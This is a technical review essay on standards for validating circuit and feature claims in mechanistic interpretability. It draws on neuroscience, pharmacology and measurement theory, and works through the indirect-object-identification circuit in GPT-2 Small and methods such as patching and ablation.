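# Validating causal claims in mechanistic interpretability: standards from neuroscience, pharmacology and measurement theory

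## What circuit and feature claims say, and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A typical finding is that a few parts of a network produce a behaviour. For example, two components might make the model continue a repeated phrase, or a certain pattern of activity might make it refuse a request. These are causal claims, and other sciences have worked for much longer on how to support such claims. Neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from what an animal loses without it. Pharmacologists study how a drug's effect grows with the dose and what else the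 drug changes. Measurement theory, which developed largely around psychological testing, deals with how consistent a score is across repeated measurements and whether it reflects the trait of interest.

The best-known circuit claim concerns a small grammatical task. Most English readers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, does the same. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes this behaviour to 26 of the model's internal components and proposes a role for each.

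### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Training sets the model's weights, while its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Most interpretability experiments measure or alter the activations.

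GPT-2 Small, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts out as a code for the token itself, and every layer adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits. Because components only add to the stream, an experimenter can replace one component's contribution without directly changing the other terms in the sum. However, later layers take the altered stream as input, so their outputs may also change.

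Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, reads mostly from the positions with high weights, and writes a transformed version of that information into the current position's stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers write "9.6" for head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

Single entries in an activation vector often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers instead look for features, which are directions or subspaces in the activations that each stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained separately to find candidate features. It approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set, and its training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once. For example, GPT-2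 Small's residual stream has 768 numbers per position, so an SAE with 32 times as many features would have 24,576, with only a small fraction active on any one token. Training does not assign meanings to the features, so people or other language models label them afterwards, usually from the passages on which each feature is most active.

Steering adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength, to a model's activations while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction for refusal that Arditi and colleagues studied in 2024. This direction is the average of the activations on prompts that the model refuses minus the average on matched prompts that it answers. Intervening on it can strongly change how the model treats a request.

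### From correlation to cause

Mechanistic Validity, a framework for assessing circuit claims that appeared online in May 2026, gives these claims a standard form: component C implements computation T in model M. In the running example, C might be head 9.9, M is GPT-2 Small, and T is "copy the name to which the head attends into the prediction". A feature claim replaces C with a direction. For example, it might say that a particular direction represents refusal and that the model uses it to determine whether to answer.

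Most of the claim's content is in T, the function it assigns to the component. Many experiments can support the claim that head 9.9 matters for the task. The claim that the head copies names is much more specific, and evidence that the head matters is not enough to establish it, because a component can matter to a behaviour for many reasons. For instance, it may supply a constant that every later layer relies on.

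Researchers use these terms more loosely than the formula suggests. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. Barez and colleagues also require activity along the feature to predict the concept and be causally relevant to its expression, so a direction could meet the first definition but not the second. The meaning of "circuit" varies too. Some researchers build circuits from features, while others, including Wang and colleagues, build them from whole attention heads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that such words can refer to different causal quantities in different papers, which makes the results hard to compare.

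Correlation cannot settle a claim of this form. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the Mary-and-John task, provides an example. At the end of the sentence, three heads in GPT-2 Small attend strongly to the correct name and raise its score. Two other heads have much the same attention pattern but lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Anyone who looked only at attention would have put all five heads in one group.

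A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded, but not that later parts of the model use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have detected a correlate of the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this on synthetic data. Probes recovered a property considerably above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task, because the networks had encoded it incidentally. Networks with less capacity encoded less of this irrelevant information, so a probe's accuracy depends partly on the model's spare capacity. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

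### Ablation, patching and interchange

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value to see what the model loses. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the usual average level of their inputs. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used the component's mean activation over sentences of the same template that contain three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This mean keeps the information that all such sentences share, such as that a name belongs at this point, but removes information about which name it is and whether one has occurred twice.

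The usual measure on this task is the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which is positive when the model prefers the right answer. When Wang and colleagues ablated the first MLP layer, for example, the average logit difference changed sign, so the model needs that layer for the task. This does not show that the layer does anything specific to names, since the same ablation might well damage many other behaviours.

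Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see what changes. For example, an experimenter runs the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which is the original sentence with its first two names swapped. The experimenter saves the output of four particular heads and inserts it while the model runs on the original sentence. When Wang and colleagues did this over many sentences, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had a higher logit than "Mary" on average. The two sentences have the same correct answer, "Mary", and differ only in the order of the first two names, so the four heads must carry information about position that the model uses.

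An interchange intervention also swaps internal values between two inputs, but it starts from a proposed algorithm that predicts the outcome. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with a network that does basic arithmetic. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network adding three numbers first adds the first two and stores their sum at a certain location. If the base input is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source input is 4 + 5 + 6, that location should hold 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run. Moving the source value into the base run should then yield 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the location plays no part in the answer. An output of 15, the source total, would suggest that it holds the sum of all three numbers rather than the first two.

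Real networks seldom pass every such test. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a graded score, interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the outputs match after 900 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.90. Each score applies to one alignment, which pairs each variable in the algorithm with a place in the network. A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong or only that the alignment pairs its variables with the wrong places.

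### The proposed circuit for indirect object identification

In each sentence of the IOI task, an opening clause introduces two people, and a main clause repeats one of them, the subject, who gives or says something to the other. The model has to supply the name of the other person, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, each also used with the first two names reversed, and a list of 100 first names. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object and the subject, and it scored the indirect object higher 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the correct name was 49%, so the model often gave substantial probability to continuations that were neither name.

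Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows a short algorithm:

1. Identify the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They assign the work to 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Proposed job in the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first mention |
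| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal by another route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pass the signal on and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
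| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over name moving when the name movers are missing |

Later accounts of this circuit give different numbers of heads, and the heads are easy to miscount in the original paper. The experiments in its main text identify only two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, which would bring the circuit's total to 23. An appendix adds heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy" because their attention is more diffuse.

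They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's contribution only along chosen routes. This separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its effects through other heads. They first patched the direct routes to the logits, which identified the name movers and the negative name movers. They then patched the routes into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found the S-inhibition heads. Going back one more step, they found the duplicate token and induction heads.

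Showing that a head affects the output does not establish what the head does, so Wang and colleagues ran further experiments on each group. For the name movers, they simulated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, the four heads in the patching example above, they separated two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. Inverting the position signal alone brought the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while inverting the identity signal alone brought it only to 1.77. Inverting both almost fully reversed it, to −3.16.

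The evidence is weaker elsewhere in the circuit. Wang and colleagues say they left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they did not investigate how the induction heads produce a position signal, a role such heads were not previously known for. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers. The circuit also includes only attention heads, with every MLP left running as normal. Ablating any single MLP after the first does little harm, but ablating all of them together takes the logit difference to −1.1. The paper gives an account of how heads route names through the model, taking the MLPs' computations as given.

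### Four kinds of validity

The evidence for the IOI circuit is too mixed for a yes-or-no answer to whether the circuit is real. Social scientists faced the same problem with experiments on schools and public programmes, where a study could be sound in one respect and worthless in another. Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell distinguished four kinds of validity in 1979 and revised the scheme with William Shadish in 2002. Their scheme applies to circuits with little change.

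Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether an effect exists and how large it is. For a circuit claim, the question is whether the effect would hold on a new sample of prompts. A drop in logit difference averaged over a few sentences could reflect the peculiarities of those sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged their path-patching results over more than 200 sentence pairs.

Internal validity concerns whether the supposed cause produced the effect under the conditions of the study. In an ablation study, the output may change because the component's information was lost or because the intervention had some side effect. Zero ablation can have such a side effect because it also removes the component's average activation, which later components may rely on.

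Construct validity concerns whether what the experimenter did and measured justifies the terms the paper uses to describe it. For the IOI circuit, the question is whether the evidence justifies the name "name mover". The copying test supports the name. However, on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name mover, negative name mover and backup name mover heads also affected the score of the correct next token, whether or not that token was a name. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads have a role beyond the task. If so, "name mover" may describe one use of a more general copying mechanism.

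External validity is how far a result extends past the cases studied, to other wordings, other methods of intervention and other models. The IOI sentences all come from the same 15 templates. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model in the family, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

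The borrowed disciplines supply tests for different parts of this scheme. Neuroscience contributes lesion and dissociation experiments, which bear mostly on internal validity. Pharmacology contributes dose–response curves and measures of selectivity, and measurement theory contributes tests of reliability and of agreement between methods. The Mechanistic Validity framework also sorts such tests by validity type. Its paper *The Five Validity Types* traces the approach to Cook, Campbell and Shadish but uses its own list: construct, internal, external, measurement and interpretive validity. Interpretive validity concerns whether the evidence supports the explanation given of the mechanism. Each type has a parent discipline: philosophy of science for construct validity, neuroscience for internal, pharmacology for external, measurement theory for measurement, and interpretability research itself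 for interpretive.

The tests don't fit this pairing neatly. The framework puts agreement between methods under philosophy of science, although the classic treatment, by Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959, belongs to measurement theory. Selectivity appears under external validity, but if a head affects every task equally, that casts doubt on the label given to the head as much as on how widely the claim applies. The new scheme has no heading for statistical conclusion validity, so sampling error, which the older four validity types treat separately, is easier to overlook.

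## Stating the claim: the construct, the causal quantity and the assumptions

The claim "head 9.9 is a name-mover head" does not specify which observations would count against the label, how large the head's effect is and on what measure, or what must be true for the experiments to support the claim. Researchers need to settle these points before the first experiment, because if they wait until they have seen the results, they can choose answers that fit almost any outcome.

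### A label as a set of predictions

A researcher can compute the attention pattern of head 9.9 on any sentence. "Name-mover head" is a construct, a theoretical entity that the researcher infers from such observations. Anxiety and intelligence are also constructs, since nobody can observe them directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things. They called this set of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect constructs with each other, but at least some must involve observations.

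In their hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Reporting that correlation requires no interpretation. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety explains all of these results, but if the test measured ambition, its scores should also have correlated with social class and vocational aims.

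A similar network for head 9.9 might look like this:

| If head 9.9 is a name mover | Evidence so far | Result that would count against the label |
|---|---|---|
| It attends to the correct name at the last token | Observed, but negative name movers have much the same pattern | It attends mostly to other words |
| Its output raises the score of the name it attends to | In simulations, that name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases | The attended name's score does not rise |
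| S-inhibition heads turn its attention away from the repeated name | Patching the routes into the name movers' queries picked out these heads | Its attention stays the same when their signal changes |
| It does this for names in particular | On random repeated tokens, most heads of this kind also affect tokens that are not names | It copies other words just as readily |

The evidence in the last row already gives some reason to doubt the label. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case. An investigator finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities share a common factor, and interprets it as skill with words. Then a block-design test with instructions given in pantomime is found to measure the same factor strongly. The investigator can keep the factor but has to change its description. Researchers could likewise keep head 9.9 in the circuit and rename it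 a copying head.

This freedom to revise has limits. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a claim cannot be maintained after repeated negative results, because such results show that the construct is too loosely defined to yield testable predictions. They also require investigators to publish the network. If one researcher uses "name mover" for any head that copies names and another only for heads that copy nothing else, the same evidence will convince only the first. Even when researchers agree on the network, a failed prediction does not show whether the label is wrong, the method is unsuitable, or the prompts do not engage the mechanism.

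Some constructs in interpretability have denser nomological networks than the name mover. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, depends on a previous token head in an earlier layer, and helps the model continue repeated sequences. Induction heads also form during training at about the time of a sudden change in the loss curve. Each of these predictions could fail separately. The evidence for name movers, by contrast, comes mostly from the one task on which Wang and colleagues found them. Even in psychology, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

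### Whether the construct has to exist

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give a realist account in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They reject the idea that validity depends on a network of relations, and want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

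For a circuit claim, the existence condition concerns the function rather than head 9.9, which is a block of weights and clearly exists. GPT-2 Small must contain a name-copying operation, not just several effects that resemble one on 15 templates. The causal condition concerns the score. A fall in the logit difference is by itself a poor measure of lost name moving, because ablating the first MLP layer also lowers the logit difference. Path patching comes closer to meeting the condition set by Borsboom and colleagues, since it can confine the change to the route from the head to the logits.

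The choice of view matters when two methods return different circuits for the same behaviour. If a circuit is defined as whatever a particular method returns, the two methods measure different constructs and their results do not conflict. A realist must conclude that at least one method is wrong or that the model contains both circuits. On the network view, the disagreement is evidence against the prediction that the two methods measure the same thing, and researchers may revise either the methods or the construct.

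Zhao (2022), in *Measuring the non-existent*, objects that researchers can rarely justify assuming that the entity exists. She would begin with validation in practice and posit existence only when that is scientifically useful. The objection has less force for neural networks than for personality traits, because researchers can inspect every weight and trace the process that produces a score. But they must still choose the categories they use to describe the weights. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct, and both can be in doubt here. An experiment might measure copying accurately even if "name mover" is a poor way to classify heads.

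### Naming the cause

A well-controlled experiment can show that an intervention had an effect without showing which part of the intervention produced it. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional research group that sends postcards to people summoned for jury service in Riverside County, California. A random half of the postcards mention fines and imprisonment, and these raise turnout by 10% compared with a plain reminder. The group concludes that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout", then repeats the experiment in more affluent Orange County and finds no effect.

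Esterling and colleagues write the general form of such a claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the conditions. It can be false in four ways:

- The cause is something else. The enforcement postcard had a longer text, and the length may have mattered more than the threat.
- The relationship is not causal. By chance, people who already planned to attend may have received more of the threatening postcards.
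- The effect is something else. Clerks may have recorded excused absences as attendance.
- The conditions are wrong. The message may work only in some communities.

Random assignment deals with only the second problem. Without assumptions about the other three, the group can conclude only that whatever it did affected whatever it measured, at that place and time.

Patching has the same difficulty, because replacing a head's output changes everything the head writes. The S-inhibition heads, for example, carry both the position and the identity of the repeated name, and inverting the position signal had the larger effect. A researcher who replaced the whole output and attributed the effect to identity would have chosen the weaker of the two signals. The outcome also needs to be specified carefully, because the logit difference falls whether the logit for "Mary" falls or the logit for "John"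 rises.

Esterling and colleagues therefore reject the traditional view that internal validity comes first. They argue that the general claim does not follow deductively from the data if any of the assumptions is missing. Incomplete evidence can still make a claim more credible. Their point about labels matters even more for neural networks. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, so treated and untreated cases hardly differ in other ways, which is the main worry in social science. Most of the remaining risk is that the researcher mislabels the cause or generalises too far.

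### Choosing the causal quantity

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts causal questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is refusal, where *h* is the activations at some layer and *y* is whether the model refuses.

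An associational question is whether the activations *h* predict refusal *y*, that is, whether p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*). Suppose a model refuses half of all test prompts but 90% of those with high activity along some direction in a layer. As with a probe, this result shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but it does not show that the layer computes refusal, because a concept from an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the answer.

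An interventional question is whether setting the activations changes refusal. Pearl writes this as p(*y* | do(*h* := *h′*)), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of observing it. If setting *h* to *h′* raises the refusal rate from 50% to 80%, then changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested. That evidence would not justify calling this "the refusal mechanism" or expecting the same effect on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

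The top rung concerns single cases. If a jailbreak succeeded on one prompt, a researcher may ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a causal model of how the variables depend on each other.

A researcher can rerun a model with the same prompt, weights and random seed while changing one activation, and so observe the counterfactual output for that exact change. A doctor has no equivalent, because the same patient cannot be observed both with and without a drug. Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too pessimistic for some claims about neural networks. Their concern does apply to counterfactuals about concepts. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has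 no answer until researchers justify a link between "recognised as harmful" and particular activation values, and decide which other values to hold fixed.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The study assigned claims to rungs partly by their verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates". These verbs may be conventions of the field, so the figure measures how readers could interpret the claims more than what the writers meant.

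Choosing a rung still leaves the quantity itself to define. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. For an ablation of head 9.9, it could be:

effect = average over prompts of (normal logit difference − logit difference with the head's output replaced by its mean)

The estimand depends on the prompts, the replacement value, the outcome measure and how the experimenter treats later layers. If later layers can respond to the ablation, the experiment measures the head's total effect. If the experimenter holds them fixed, it measures the direct effect. Both estimates can be correct and still differ widely, because backup name movers partly take over when the name movers are missing.

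An estimand is identifiable when the available evidence rules out every value but one. Often the evidence narrows the possibilities only to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that fit the experiments so far equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

### From "this head matters" to "this head runs this algorithm"

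The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. In the IOI example, the computation is to supply the name of the person receiving something. The algorithm is Wang and colleagues' three steps, the last of which outputs the one remaining name. The attention heads are part of the implementation.

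The claim that head 9.9 matters links a part of the model to the behaviour without specifying an algorithm, whereas the claim that head 9.9 outputs the name that remains after the model removes duplicates specifies a particular set of steps. An algorithm that removes the giver's name and outputs the other one would give the same answers on the original templates. Ablating head 9.9 should lower the logit difference under both algorithms, since both end by copying a name.

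They give different results on a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so removing every repeated name leaves nothing to output, while removing the giver leaves "Mary". A claim at the algorithmic level needs tests of this kind, or interventions on the intermediate steps. More ablations of head 9.9 on the original sentences would not help to test it.

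### The assumptions behind each method

Economists who claim that a policy caused an outcome usually state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which their data can support the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same, and they list assumptions for four common methods. The third row below covers causal abstraction, the approach behind interchange interventions.

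| Method | What has to hold | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components cover all causal pathways; the patch does not activate a dormant parallel route; the metric reflects the behaviour of interest | The effect comes through a route that the model does not normally use |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features match the model's own and are not an arbitrary rotation of them; they do not divide into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; together they cover everything causally relevant | A feature changes behaviour when steered but is a mixture of several others |
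| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm survives intervention; the search for an alignment finds genuine matches | A flexible search fits an alignment by chance |
| Probing with ablation | The information sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the behaviour changes because the concept is gone | Ablation has no effect because copies of the information remain elsewhere |

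There is already evidence against some of these assumptions. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that patching a subspace can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Leask and colleagues (2025) reported that about a third of a larger SAE's features were missing from a smaller one.

The number of assumptions a researcher needs depends on the claim. A researcher must assume that the chosen components cover all pathways to claim that "these 26 heads are the whole circuit", but not to claim that "patching this head changes the logit difference by 2 on these prompts". The second patching assumption fails when researchers ablate the name movers, because backup heads take over. Wang and colleagues reported this, so researchers can disclose a broken assumption without using the vocabulary of identification.

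### The disclosure audit

Lin and Liu also audited ten papers to see whether they state such assumptions. They chose the papers to cover different methods and venues, so the sample cannot show how common a practice is in the field. One coder rated each paper. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a validation metric, such as faithfulness or an ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it. Three did so in part. The two that did not were both mainly critiques of methods.

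Two coders then rated 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again recorded no dedicated section, but this is almost no evidence that the papers lack one, since an abstract cannot show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract but only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take the low figure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule or abstracts too short to settle the question would produce the same result. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation metric in place of assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved.

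The paper also treats the IOI work carelessly. It describes Wang and colleagues as patching ten heads, although their circuit has 26, and faults them for not addressing a concern that it credits to a later paper by Makelov and colleagues. The audit supports the modest conclusion that readers of ten prominent papers had to piece together the assumptions for themselves.

Lin and Liu's slogan, "Validation is not identification", does not depend on these counts, and it is right when two explanations predict the same result. Suppose that patching a subspace raises the logit difference by 2. The model may normally use that subspace, or the patch may have activated a route that is usually idle. If both explanations predict a rise of 2, the score is not evidence for one over the other, and running more prompts would only measure the rise more precisely.

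A validation result helps to identify a mechanism to the extent that rival explanations predict a different result. Strictly separating validation from identification therefore goes too far as a general rule. In Geiger and colleagues' addition test, the proposed algorithm and its rivals predict different outputs, so the test both validates the hypothesis and narrows the alternatives. Lin and Liu themselves list completeness and monosemanticity (one concept per feature) both as validation metrics and as identification assumptions. A good test of completeness is also evidence about the completeness assumption.

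Their proposed remedy is still useful. A paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list its assumptions with reasons for believing them. For each core assumption, it would also give a test or a possible refutation and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed. They acknowledge the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for substance.

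### One claim rewritten

The vague claim is "head 9.9 moves names". A testable version could read:

> In GPT-2 Small, on new sentences from the IOI templates, head 9.9 directly raises the score of whichever of the two names it attends to, relative to the other.

To test it, an experimenter forces the head to put all its attention at the last token on "Mary", and then all of it on "John". Only the head's direct contribution to the logits may change. For each sentence, the experimenter computes:

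D = logit difference with attention on "Mary" − logit difference with attention on "John"

The logit difference is again the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and the estimand is the average of D over such sentences. A head that copies names raises "Mary" in one run and "John" in the other, so D is positive. If the head favours the correct answer wherever it attends, or raises both names equally, D is zero. A negative name mover gives a negative D. The researcher might decide to drop the label if D is positive in fewer than 450 of 500 new sentences. That threshold is a matter of judgement, but the researcher has to choose it, along with the metric and the sentences, before seeing the results.

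The test relies on two main assumptions. First, the residual stream at each name's position must still carry that name's identity when it reaches layer 9. Otherwise, a D near zero could reflect missing information rather than a failure to copy. Second, full attention on one token must keep the head's output within its normal range. The experimenter can check this by repeating the test with attention weights that the head shows on ordinary sentences. The claim covers only the direct route, so it doesn't include how later heads respond.

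The word "names" needs a separate test. The experimenter can replace both names with ordinary nouns and compute D from the nouns' scores. If D is about as large as before, "copying head" is the better label. The word "names" is the part of the original claim most likely to fail, given the earlier result on random tokens.

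## Testing necessity and sufficiency by removing and restoring components

The test of head 9.9 covered one head and one route to the output. Wang and colleagues make a larger claim, that 26 heads in GPT-2 Small together carry out the IOI task, and supporting it takes two experiments. In the first, the experimenter removes only those 26 heads. A large drop in task performance is evidence that the circuit is necessary. In the second, the experimenter keeps the 26 heads and removes the other 118. If the model still performs the task, the circuit is sufficient.

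Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Chang and Bergen (2025) explain in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a circuit that performs one step of a task may be necessary but cannot do the task alone. A circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere may be sufficient even though removing it does not harm the model's performance. They add that removing a circuit from the full model cannot establish sufficiency, because the circuit may rely on features that other parts of the model compute.

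Before running either experiment, the researcher has to choose the prompts, the metric, the replacement value and the unit to replace, and each choice can change the result.

### Prompts and contrast prompts

A patching experiment needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a contrast prompt (often called "corrupted") that differs from it in a chosen respect. Patching detects only components whose activations differ between the two. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find components that deal with the person but miss any that make the answer a country, since both answers are countries.

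Several contrasts are possible for "Mary and John … John", where the answer is "Mary":

| Contrast prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | The position of the correct name, but not the name |
| John and Mary … Mary | The correct name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The correct name and its position |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and no name occurs twice |

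The choice of which names to alter in a prompt affects which attention heads an experiment identifies. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) altered names in 500 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, then restored one head at a time to its clean output. They missed most of the name-mover heads when they altered only the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every technique they tried found all three when they altered the two names in the opening clause instead.

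Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching for components with prompts that differ slightly, because small differences help show what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to process.

### The metric

The logit difference suits the IOI task because each component adds to the residual stream, and so changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. It is also unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally. But on a contrast prompt that favours "John", a patch that only damages the model may lower the logit for "John" and look like a partial recovery of "Mary". The experimenter should therefore check the two logits separately.

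Probability is a less suitable measure than logit difference. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss components that make the correct answer less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 3% on the contrast prompts, so no head could lower it by more than 3 points. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the 2.7-point drop they required to count a negative effect. They did detect the head when they used logit difference.

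Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the intervention and is zero when the two are identical. It penalises changes in either direction, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

Researchers usually rescale the result of a patch:

patching recovery = (patched − contrast) / (clean − contrast)

Each term is a logit difference. In the patched run, the model receives the contrast prompt with some activations copied from the clean run. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the contrast prompt and 1.4 after patching. The recovery is (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.70. A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery.

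### The replacement value

Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, and no value is neutral. For example, an attention head's output along one direction might be 6 when the repeated name comes first and 4 when it comes second.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0, which is far from anything the head produces. This removes both the position signal and the constant of about 5, so a large drop in performance might come from losing either one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, suggests zero ablation only where no contrast prompt is available.

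Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which keeps the constant and removes the signal. But the head never outputs 5 on any prompt, so later layers may respond in ways they normally would not. The mean also depends on which sentences are averaged. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that one name is repeated, so it would remove less than the average Wang and colleagues used, which came from sentences with three different names.

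Resampling, which is activation patching from a contrast prompt, sets the head's output to 4 instead of 6. The head does produce 4 on the contrast prompt, but that value carries the information that the repeated name comes second. The logit difference may then fall because the right signal is missing or because a wrong one is present, so resampling can exaggerate the effect of removing the information alone.

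Researchers disagree about how serious the problem with mean ablation is. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, regard mean and resample ablation as the more principled choices because both keep activations closer to their usual distribution. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an opposing argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with either means or zeros takes the model too far from activations it could really have. In the example, 5 is closer than 0 to the head's normal outputs but still isn't one of them.

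A fourth option is to replace the component's output with the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss, as Li and Janson (2024) do in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They report that circuit searches using this method find smaller circuits with lower loss than searches using earlier ablation methods. Optimising the constant avoids overstating a component's importance because of damage caused by a badly chosen constant. But it also gives the component the lowest importance that any single constant could give it on those data, and the constant may again be a value that the component never produces.

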